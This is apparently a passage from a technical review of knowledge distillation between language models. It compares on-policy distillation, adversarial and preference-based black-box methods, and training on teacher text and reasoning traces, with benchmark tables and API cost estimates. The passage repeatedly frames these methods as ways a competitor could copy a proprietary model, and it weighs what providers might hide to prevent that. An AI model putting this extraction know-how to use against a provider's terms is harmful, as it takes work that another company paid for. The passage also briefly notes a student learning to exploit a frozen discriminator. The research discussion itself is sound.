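On-policy distillation needs about 30 times less computation than training on the teacher's text if the teacher has to generate that text, and 9 times less if the text already exists. But Thinking Machines estimated the computation for training on text by extrapolation. The student's score had been rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, and they extended that trend to 2 million examples without training a student on that many.

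The real saving could be larger if progress from training on text would have stalled before 70%, since the extrapolation assumes it would continue. The saving could also be smaller, because better text might have reached 70% sooner. DeepSeek's distilled version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 86% on the same test.

The two stages also used different teachers. QwQ-32B generated the text, but Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same base model that Thinking Machines was training, provided the scores. Few teachers could be closer to the student, and someone copying a competitor's model won't have such a teacher. The computation figures assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

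Thinking Machines also tested a teacher that was even closer to the student. They trained the base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. It also came close to the teacher's AIME score when it practised on a single problem, writing 5,120 solutions that the teacher scored. Reinforcement learning finds good strategies by trial and error, whereas a teacher that already has a good strategy can give the student feedback on it at every token. This makes on-policy distillation especially attractive for copying skills that another company paid to develop through reinforcement learning.

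### The same teacher signal on two kinds of text

On-policy distillation differs from training on teacher text in two ways. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the first difference by giving every student the teacher's full distribution and varying who wrote the text. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They also varied the loss and the learning rate, and ran each configuration with three random seeds.

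The source of the text made almost no difference to the best results, which averaged 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The choice of loss mattered much more. Across both text sources and all the learning rates tested, the averages stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

The contrast comes from the gradients. At any position, the forward KL gradient for each logit is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1. The reverse KL gradient depends on the logarithm of their ratio, which has no limit. If the student gives a token 10% probability and the teacher gives it one in a billion, the log ratio used as the reward is about −18. Reverse KL also gives little weight to tokens that the student rarely writes, so it works best on text that the student would produce.

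Piskorz and colleagues then replaced the full vocabulary with a single sampled token per position, and forward KL remained robust to the source of the text. When the teacher writes the text, this single-token forward KL has the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, so a developer who has only the teacher's text is already using the more robust loss.

Student-written text did help with problems harder than those in training. Among students trained on Countdown with three numbers, those trained on their own text were 10–15% more accurate on a version with four, with either loss. The advantage didn't reliably last through further reinforcement learning.

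The teacher's responses in these experiments were short, averaging between 94 and 135 tokens, so errors had little chance to compound. On mathematics problems with responses of about 620 tokens, the student that trained on its own text with reverse KL did best, as we would expect if errors compound. But each method was run only once, so this is weak evidence.

Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) studied longer reasoning in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*. They first trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 students on their teachers' solutions, then compared on-policy distillation with more training on teacher-written solutions, using the same prompts and the same number of steps and responses. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the on-policy students solved more problems in a single attempt and in up to 32 attempts, and they solved individual problems more reliably. The advantage of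 student-written text thus seems to grow with the length of the task. But these controls don't ensure that both methods used the same type of target, so the teacher's probabilities may account for some of the gain.

### One score per token or many

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student learns more when the teacher scoring its text gives probabilities for many tokens at each position instead of one. They used two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The student was a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its reasoning model. The teacher was JustRL, which other researchers had made from the same student by reinforcement learning.

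On three mathematics contests, having the teacher score just the sampled token worked about as well as having it score the 4, 16 or 64 tokens that the student considered most likely. Scoring just the single most likely token was clearly worse, and going beyond four tokens added very little.

Using one token failed because Li, Zuo and colleagues chose the student's most likely token. A small change in the student can change which token that is, so the reward fluctuates in a way that doesn't average out. Sampled tokens include less likely ones too, and over many responses they cover everything the student tends to write.

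When training goes well, the teacher's list and the student's list also overlap heavily. The tokens on both lists held 97–99% of each model's probability, and training on those tokens alone was almost as good as training on the student's full list. So for this pair of models, the full distribution added almost nothing beyond one well-chosen number. This is a single comparison, on mathematics, with a teacher made from the student. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also cites evidence from DeepSeek that training on the full vocabulary is more stable.

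Additional probabilities should matter more when the student has to learn something completely new. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.5. Forward KL pushes that token's logit up by 0.499. Reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.007 on average, because the student almost never writes the token and so is almost never rewarded for it. Armandpour and colleagues point out that this limits the method to strengthening continuations that are already plausible under the student.

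Strauss and colleagues confirmed this on a programming task that required software interfaces released after the student model. The student struggled to learn the new interfaces from the teacher with reverse KL, but succeeded with forward KL on its own text. Forward KL requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student didn't write, so the developer needs at least a top-k list at every position. Training on text from the teacher can also introduce new tokens, and Thinking Machines recommends starting that way.

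### When a better teacher doesn't help

A higher-scoring teacher sometimes doesn't improve the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student separately with two teachers. With JustRL, the student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher. With a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had also distilled from R1, the student didn't improve at all, although this teacher was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL.

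They then made JustRL the student. Distilling from the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher, erased all of JustRL's gains from reinforcement learning. Distilling from the original 1.5-billion-parameter model had almost the same effect. The two DeepSeek models had learned from the same kind of text, and they apparently gave JustRL's responses nearly the same scores despite their difference in size.

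Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the teacher must have capabilities that the student's own training didn't offer. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that GKD, Agarwal and colleagues' method, stopped helping when the teacher and student had learned from the same large dataset. A company that copies a frontier model can expect the teacher to have such capabilities.

The other condition is that the teacher and student reason in similar ways. Li, Zuo and colleagues distilled two 4-billion-parameter teachers with comparable scores into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was the released Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, and the other was a base model they had trained with reinforcement learning. The student shared more of its likely tokens with the second teacher at the start, and it ended up with higher scores when trained with that teacher. The overlap with the first teacher caught up later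 in training, but the student's scores with that teacher stayed lower.

Hong and colleagues examined a failed run in which JustRL taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had never learned to write long reasoning traces. The teacher's scores discouraged early answers. At points where the student originally gave answering a 74% probability, it gave 19% after 20 training steps and 7% after 100, below the teacher's 30%. The student had learned to keep reasoning, but its reasoning was poor. When it continued from those points after 100 steps, it reached the right answer 8% of the time, compared with 60% for the teacher.

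The training loss rose over the first 20 steps and then fell. As it fell, the student matched the teacher's predictions more closely, but on incoherent text, where those predictions were very uncertain. Here too, a closer match to the teacher did not bring better task performance.

Both groups remedied this by training the student on the teacher's text first. Hong and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter student between one and four passes through a set of teacher-written solutions. This preparation alone hardly changed its score on a mathematics benchmark, which stayed between 45.7% and 47.1%. But after 100 steps of on-policy distillation, the student with the least preparation scored 45.9% and the one with the most scored 56.2%. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher write 200,000 responses, and the student that trained on them first stayed ahead of an unprepared one throughout the on-policy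 stage. On-policy distillation thus supplements training on a large body of teacher text rather than replacing it.

The scores also become less useful as responses get longer, even though the method is meant to fix errors that compound over a long response. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off long student responses at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000, so by then it could rarely correct the solution. Training worked best with responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000.

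Even on short tasks, much of the teacher's feedback has little to do with getting the right answer. Armandpour and colleagues estimated which next tokens would lead small Qwen3 students to correct answers by having the students finish their responses many times from the same point. They then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the teacher's feedback agreed with the change that would most improve the student's chance of answering correctly. Agreement averaged about 0.03 on reading-comprehension questions and varied widely from token to token. Some disagreements between teacher and student were only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

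Agreement was higher on responses that ended in a wrong answer. For the smallest student, it averaged 0.044 on those and 0.011 on correct ones, so a developer could save money by having the teacher score mainly the wrong answers. These figures measure individual updates, not trained students. A weak signal can still add up over a billion tokens, and the results from Qwen and Thinking Machines suggest that it does.

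### What the method needs from an API

Any model with public weights can serve as the teacher, because the developer can run it and compute every log-probability. A closed model works only if its provider's API can score text that the developer supplies.

A provider that offered this function would make the method very cheap. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Thinking Machines' figure for the teacher's computation corresponds to about 1.3 billion tokens, or some 4,300 per response. The table uses Muse Glimmer's prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, and assumes 10,000 tokens for each response the teacher writes:

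| Way to raise the student from 60% to 70% | Tokens billed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The API scores the student's responses | 1.3 billion input | $400 |
| The teacher writes another 1.6 million responses | 16 billion output | $17,600 |
| The developer submits the student's text one prefix at a time | 2.8 trillion input, 1.3 billion output | $840,000 |

Checking only some positions would make the prefix workaround cheaper, but the copier would get less feedback from each response. At these prices, a copier who can't have the teacher score the student's text does better to buy more text from the teacher, even if the extrapolation to 2 million examples is several times too low.

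The copier also needs access to the teacher throughout training. It can buy teacher-written text once and reuse it, but the student changes at every step and writes new responses, which the teacher has to score before the next step.

Most of a reasoning model's response is its reasoning trace, so the API must score that too. It would have to accept the student's trace where the teacher normally writes its own, then return a log-probability for each token. Scores for the final answer alone are a poor substitute. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small Qwen3 student treated as plain arithmetic, ignoring that the ice would melt. The larger teacher gave low scores to the words that began each wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the reasoning before it.

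## Text-only substitutes for teacher scores

A teacher that returns only text can't score the student's tokens, but it can grade or correct the student's responses in words, or a separate model can judge them.

### A discriminator as the judge

In generative adversarial distillation, the separate model is a discriminator, which gives each response a single score. Chi and colleagues pair a teacher response $y_T$ with a student response $y_S$ to the same prompt $x$, and train the discriminator to score the teacher's higher by minimising

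$$L_D = -\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_T) - D(x, y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If the student's response scores 3 instead, the loss is 1.31. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the student to raise its scores. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

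The discriminator has to keep learning too, because the student soon learns to exploit a fixed one. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the student began producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, and these no longer resembled the teacher's.

In principle, the score can replace the teacher's log-probabilities. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that an ideal discriminator's score is

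$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the whole response. The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the student compares a score with the group's average. What remains is the sum of the token rewards in on-policy distillation. For "moon all night" those rewards were −3.11, 0.41 and 0.17, so the ideal score is −2.53 plus the constant.

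A real discriminator can only approximate this ratio from examples. The student also receives only the total, so a low score makes "all night" less likely as well as "moon".

Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and collected its responses to about 200,000 chat prompts. The students trained on this text for one epoch before the adversarial stage. For the evaluation, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and graded it alongside the student's, with 50 meaning equal quality. The scores below are averages over four sets of test prompts:

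| Student | Before distillation | Sequence-level distillation | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 49.6 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.9 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.7 |

The adversarial method beat sequence-level distillation by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Human annotators also preferred its responses more than half the time in nearly all comparisons. But the teacher averages only 50.3 on this scale, less than a point above the largest student before any distillation. The scale therefore leaves little room to measure what a student has learned.

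Length may also explain some of the gain, because longer answers often look more thorough to a grader. On one test set, the teacher's responses averaged 149 tokens, while the 14-billion-parameter adversarial student's averaged 263.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models as graders. The advantage over sequence-level distillation was 0.5, 0.1 or 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, depending on the grader, and 1.1, 2.4 or 1.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student. In one of their runs, the discriminator could still tell the teacher's response from the student's 89% of the time on average.

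### A reward that favours ties

The discriminator learns to rank the teacher's responses above the student's, but the student learns from differences among the scores of its own responses. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, show that these two aims conflict. Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and the student has written two responses. The average loss is 0.13 if both score 0, but 0.18 if one scores 1 and the other −1. For any given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses tie, so training pushes the discriminator toward giving good and bad responses the same score.

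The reinforcement learning step then worsens the problem by dividing the scores by their spread within the group. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 affect the student as much as scores of 1 and −1, even if the smaller difference is just noise. In a full training run, about 8.5% of groups had a spread less than 15% of the spread across all groups, and this share hardly changed during training.

Cui and colleagues make two corrections. They sort the student's scores $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(N)}$ for each prompt and add a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

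$$L_{\text{spread}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(r_{(j)} - t_j\right)^2$$

The targets $t_j$ are spread like a sample from a bell curve centred on the group's average, so ties are now penalised. Before the student learns from the scores, the method also rescales them and raises their size to the power 1.5. A score of 2 becomes 2.83 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.35, which gives clear differences more weight. Together the corrections add 0.04 seconds to a training step of about a minute.

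The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score on chat prompts rose from 48.4 to 50.2, compared with 51.2 for the teacher. Its response length fell from 438 tokens to 328, near the teacher's 329, so longer responses can't explain the gain.

Tests with fixed answers are more informative than a grader's opinion. Sequence-level distillation on GPT-5-Chat's chat responses lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student's accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, from 46.4% to 39.8%. The original adversarial method lowered it to 44.0%, while the corrected one raised it to 49.6%. Only 3.4% of the training prompts involved mathematics, so these results mostly show how well each method preserves an existing skill.

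Cui and colleagues also trained the student on 30,000 mathematics problems with long solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. The student's accuracy on the Minerva Math benchmark was 11.4% before training, 14.0% after training on text alone, 15.1% with the original adversarial method and 17.7% with the corrected one.

### Old mistakes as a contrast

Adversarial training is expensive, because the student has to write new responses at every step and the discriminator is a second model of the same size. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, drop the discriminator. They have the student answer every training prompt once, before it has learned anything from the teacher, and pair each answer with the teacher's. The student first trains on the teacher's text, then learns to prefer the teacher's answer $y_T$ to its own original one $y_S$ through direct preference optimization:

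$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q(y_T \mid x)}{q_w(y_T \mid x)} - \log\frac{q(y_S \mid x)}{q_w(y_S \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $q_w$ is the student as it was after training on the teacher's text, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more likely and the student's old answer less likely. All the probabilities come from the student, so the developer needs only text from the teacher.

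On the same chat tests, four students scored an average of 0.9 points higher than those trained with the adversarial method and about 2.3 points higher than those trained with sequence-level distillation. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on eight GPUs took about 4 hours, compared with 40 for the adversarial method, and used 27% less memory.

SODA's saving is more certain than its gain in quality. Chen and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from Chi and colleagues, who had sampled the students' answers at a temperature of 0.8. SODA's students instead always chose the most likely token, and GPT-4o graded each answer twice, in both orders. These differences could account for much of SODA's 0.9-point lead.

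Their own ablations are more reliable because they share one evaluation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.0 when they replaced its original answers with a Llama model's, and to 47.7 when they used deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini. So the student benefits from seeing its own mistakes.

But those mistakes don't have to be recent. When Chen and colleagues replaced the student's original answers with new ones partway through training, the score fell to 48.5 or 47.8, probably because the improved student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. Ma and colleagues also found old responses useful. Filling half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons raised the adversarial students' scores by 1 to 2 points. In chat at least, student-written text seems to provide much of its benefit even when it doesn't reflect the student's current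 behaviour.

### Corrections in the student's own style

A teacher can also show the student what it should have written. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) apply this to web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. The student models first train on GPT-5.5's successful attempts, then try the tasks themselves. When a student fails, the teacher finds the first mistake and rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and action at each step from there on. Every correction applies to a situation the student reached, as in the DAGGER algorithm.

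The corrections are still foreign to the student in wording. Ishmam and Marino measure this with the perplexity premium, the extra surprise per token that the student finds in the teacher's correction $y^*$ compared with its own response $y$ to the same situation $h$:

$$\Pi = -\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_i \log q(y^*_i \mid h, y^*_{<i}) + \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \log q(y_i \mid h, y_{<i})$$

Suppose the student gives each token of its own sentence a probability of 0.8 and each token of the teacher's version 0.3. The difference in log-probability is then 0.98 nats per token, so the teacher's version has 2.7 times the perplexity. In the experiments, this difference was largest in the reasoning, where perplexity could be up to ten times as high, and much smaller in the actions.

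In ordinary fine-tuning, the tokens the student predicts as least likely contribute most to the loss. The action that fixes a mistake accounts for only a few percent of that loss, so the student trains mostly on the teacher's phrasing. Ishmam and Marino therefore show the teacher three samples of the student's writing and ask it to match their style without changing the teacher's decision. They also give more weight to reasoning that makes the student more likely to choose the corrected action, and discourage unnecessary changes to how the student reasons.

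With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student, the source and style of the corrections made a large difference:

| Source of the corrections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Teacher takes over and finishes the task | 17.5% |
| Student corrects itself | 24.3% |
| Teacher corrects, then student rephrases | 25.9% |
| Teacher corrects in its own style | 33.0% |
| Teacher corrects in the student's style | 41.1% |

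Before any corrections, the student completed 29.8% of the tasks. The standard errors are between 2 and 3 points, so corrections in the teacher's style may have added nothing, while those in the student's style clearly helped. They also needed only 392 steps from 15 failed attempts. But the teacher completes 70.9% of the tasks, and all the students stayed below 8% on live websites.

### Substitutes that need less from the teacher

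The simplest substitute is to collect several teacher responses to each prompt. Five responses give five samples of the teacher's distribution for the first token. But the responses soon diverge, and from then on the training data again has only one sample per context. Extra responses therefore provide more information about different ways to solve a problem than about the teacher's probabilities at each step.

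A developer who can check answers can discard the teacher's wrong ones. If the teacher solves a problem 70% of the time, a student that copies its distribution will still fail 30% of the time, however many log-probabilities it is trained on. Training only on the correct solutions gives the student a better target than the teacher's own distribution. However, filtering can't help with problems the teacher never solves, and it keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Ishmam and Marino kept only successful teacher attempts for the first stage of training, but they didn't train a student on unfiltered attempts, so it's unclear how much the filtering helped.

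Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no teacher. In the Qwen team's experiment, it achieved more than half of on-policy distillation's gain on AIME 2024 but used much more compute. It works poorly when the student rarely succeeds. If a student solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 8% of the time, and the student learns nothing from the other groups. For web agents, which take many steps per attempt and get one reward at the end, reinforcement learning raised the two Qwen students' success rates by about one percentage point and lowered a Gemma student's from 29.4% to 20.7%.

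### A comparison with real log-probabilities

Chi, Ma, Chen, Cui and their colleagues, as well as Ishmam and Marino, compare their methods only with others that don't use the teacher's log-probabilities. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, also include students trained with those log-probabilities. In their method, the teacher writes four solutions to a problem, compares them with the student's eight attempts and draws up a rubric of weighted criteria, such as whether a factorisation is correct. The teacher then checks each attempt against the rubric, and the attempt's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

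They distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter one, both without reasoning mode. The scores are averages over four mathematics contests:

| Training | What the teacher returns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Text | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation | Log-probabilities | 32.8 |
| ExOPD, a variant from *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) | Log-probabilities | 35.3 |
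| Rubric grading | Text | 45.9 |

The teacher scored 56.5. On-policy distillation scored 15.5 points higher than training on the teacher's text, and rubric grading, which gives feedback in words, scored 28.6 points higher than that same baseline. Rubric grading also matched on-policy distillation's best AIME 2024 score in 5.5 hours, compared with 34.4 hours for on-policy distillation.

This doesn't show that log-probabilities are worth less than text in general, because the teacher did far more work for the rubric students, writing solutions and criteria and then grading every attempt. All the on-policy students also shared one set of reinforcement learning settings, which may not suit a reward for every token. Piskorz and colleagues found that reverse KL is sensitive to the learning rate.

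Much of the gain may come simply from rewarding correct answers. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the full method raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 24.2 to 65.0. The score reached 62.5 when GPT-5.2 gave each attempt a single overall grade, and 60.8 with criteria based on the problem alone. Checking attempts against an answer key can also reward correct answers, but Hong, Wang and colleagues leave that option out of their main comparisons.

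Generative adversarial distillation reached only 27.5 in the same experiment. Its discriminator starts as a copy of the student, so it probably can't recognise a correct solution to a problem the student can't solve. It can still learn what the teacher's writing looks like, which may be enough for chat.

How well the text-only methods work therefore depends on the task. In mathematics, a developer whose teacher can grade the student's work may not need log-probabilities. In chat, the adversarial method and SODA typically add one or two points over training on the teacher's text, but nobody in these experiments measured how much log-probabilities would have added. Chi and colleagues tested one open teacher, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only with Llama students, whose different tokenizer rules out the standard soft loss. They could have made the comparison with a smaller Qwen2.5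 student.

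## Instruction-following clones and reasoning models trained on text alone

The best-known imitations of commercial models used none of these substitutes. Their developers simply fine-tuned an open model on text from a stronger one.

In 2023 a Stanford team made Alpaca by training LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions with responses from GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers trained it on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, and estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Both datasets were cheap. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, puts the price of a few thousand API queries at tens of dollars, so Alpaca's data would have cost a few hundred dollars. The ShareGPT conversations cost Vicuna's developers nothing in API fees, because other people had already paid for them or used the free service.

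### Clones that copied ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such clones really matched ChatGPT. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best clone's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

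Tests with fixed answers gave a very different picture. Training on the conversations didn't improve the clones on any benchmark of knowledge, coding or problem solving, and it made some scores worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, the results were:

| Student | No ChatGPT text | Broad conversations | 6,000 short factual questions and answers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
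| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the clone with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the clone, the same as ChatGPT's. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best clone wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

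The right text can close part of the shortfall without probabilities. Training on the 6,000 factual questions and answers, which were plain text, closed 5 points of the smaller model's 14-point gap to ChatGPT and 7 of the larger model's 11. Missing probabilities remain a possible explanation for the shortfall, since ChatGPT didn't return any, but probabilities describe only the contexts in which the student has them. If nobody in the conversations asks who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-0*, the teacher's token distributions for those conversations won't contain the answer in any usable form.

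A small dataset and a weak base model explain the result better. Gudibande and colleagues note that the conversations amounted to about a thousandth of the pretraining text, too little to supply the knowledge LLaMA lacked. Scores improved steadily with a larger base model but not with more conversations.

Even the success with factual questions may have little to do with learning new facts. Six thousand examples can't cover much of the Natural Questions benchmark, but they can teach a model to reply in a few words, which helps on a test that requires an exact match. A model trained on long, chatty answers would lose points on such a test, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch caused some of the declines. They also note that they tried only simple ways of collecting data and only supervised fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore shows that a modest amount of general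 conversation can't turn a weak model into a strong one, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a model can learn from text.

### DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models

The limit turned out to be much higher when the text included the teacher's reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models that learned from R1's text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples and used no reinforcement learning on them. The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved, with R1 and a model trained by reinforcement learning for comparison:

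| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
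| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

GPT-4o, then one of the leading models without long reasoning, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024. Even the smallest student scored almost 20 points higher, although it did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student came within 10 points of R1 on every test.

DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. The version distilled from R1 scored almost 26 points higher on AIME and 17 higher on LiveCodeBench. R1's methods also came from reinforcement learning, but on a base model with 671 billion parameters. The smaller model seems to have learned strategies from R1's text that it couldn't find by trial and error in its own training run.

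The advantage isn't always so large. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) cites a similar comparison by Mistral, in which a 24-billion-parameter student averaged 60.7 after distillation and 58.9 after reinforcement learning.

### What a reasoning trace contains

In one AIME 2024 problem, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Solvers must count the starting pile sizes, up to 2,024, for which the second player can force a win. The answer is 809.

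A student trained only on the problem and its answer, 809, learns almost nothing it can use on other problems. The solution starts by working through small piles, which shows that the player to move loses with 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 or 12 counters left. The losing piles are therefore multiples of five and multiples of five plus two. Up to 2,024 there are 404 of the first kind, excluding the empty pile, and 405 of the second, for a total of 809. A trace makes each of these steps a training target, so the student practises working through small cases, looking for a pattern and counting, all of which are useful in other problems.

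A rough calculation shows how much more information a reasoning trace could give the student than the final answer alone. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each conveys at most 10 bits. On contest problems from 2024, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. If each token conveyed only a tenth of a bit to the student, the trace would convey nearly 90 times as much as the answer.

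This also makes log-probabilities less useful without the trace. By the time the teacher outputs "809", it assigns that number a probability close to 1, and the positions where its predictions were uncertain are in the trace. If a provider hides or summarises its traces, as some now do, the log-probabilities of the remaining text lose most of their value too.

### Experiments that remove the trace

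Boizard and colleagues measured the value of traces by having one teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answer the same prompts twice, with its reasoning mode on and off. They trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on 1.3 million general prompts with one kind of response or the other. The table shows average scores on mathematics problems that require a written answer and on general multiple-choice questions:

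| Student | Mathematics, no traces | Mathematics, traces | Multiple choice, no traces | Multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Reasoning traces added between 15 and 21 points in mathematics for every student except the smallest. Liu and colleagues' students gained at most 2.4 points on average from GKD, which uses the teacher's probabilities, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ. A provider that wants to protect its model's mathematical ability would probably gain far more by hiding the reasoning than by hiding the probabilities.

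Some of the improvement comes from the extra computation that students trained on traces do before they answer, since their responses are 7 to 15 times as long. These students also take more computation to train. When Boizard and colleagues compared students trained with the same amount of computation, a larger student without traces did at least as well as a smaller one with them. On general multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter student without traces roughly matched the 3-billion-parameter student with traces and needed a fifth of the training computation.

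Traces can also harm a student's performance. In a second experiment, where students trained only on 300,000 mathematics problems, traces lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter student's mathematics score from 14.5 to 9.2. The smallest students tended to write long, repetitive traces. Traces also make responses 5 to 20 times as long, which raises the cost for a copier, who usually pays by the token. Most of the benefit remained when only a quarter of the examples had traces and the student saw them last.

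Jiang approached the same question from the provider's side and tested ways of altering responses to make them less useful to a copier. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, so the reasoning at stake was the working it shows in an ordinary response. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student trained on its responses to 10,000 prompts, about a third of them in mathematics and a third in programming. HumanEval+ tests programming, and MT-Bench uses another model to grade conversation from 1 to 10:

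| Responses the student trained on | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 |
| Paraphrased as freely as possible | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 |
| 30% replaced with wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 |

Removing the worked steps was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. The programming score didn't fall, probably because a program still contains every step of its method after the comments are removed.

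The 31.4% may reflect damaged answers in the training data as well as missing steps. Jiang also measured how much each defence would hurt ordinary customers, and removing the working cut the teacher's score on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the steps from a finished solution should leave its final answer unchanged, so the procedure apparently lost or damaged many answers too. A provider whose model reasons separately and then writes a clean answer could hide the reasoning with much less harm to its customers.

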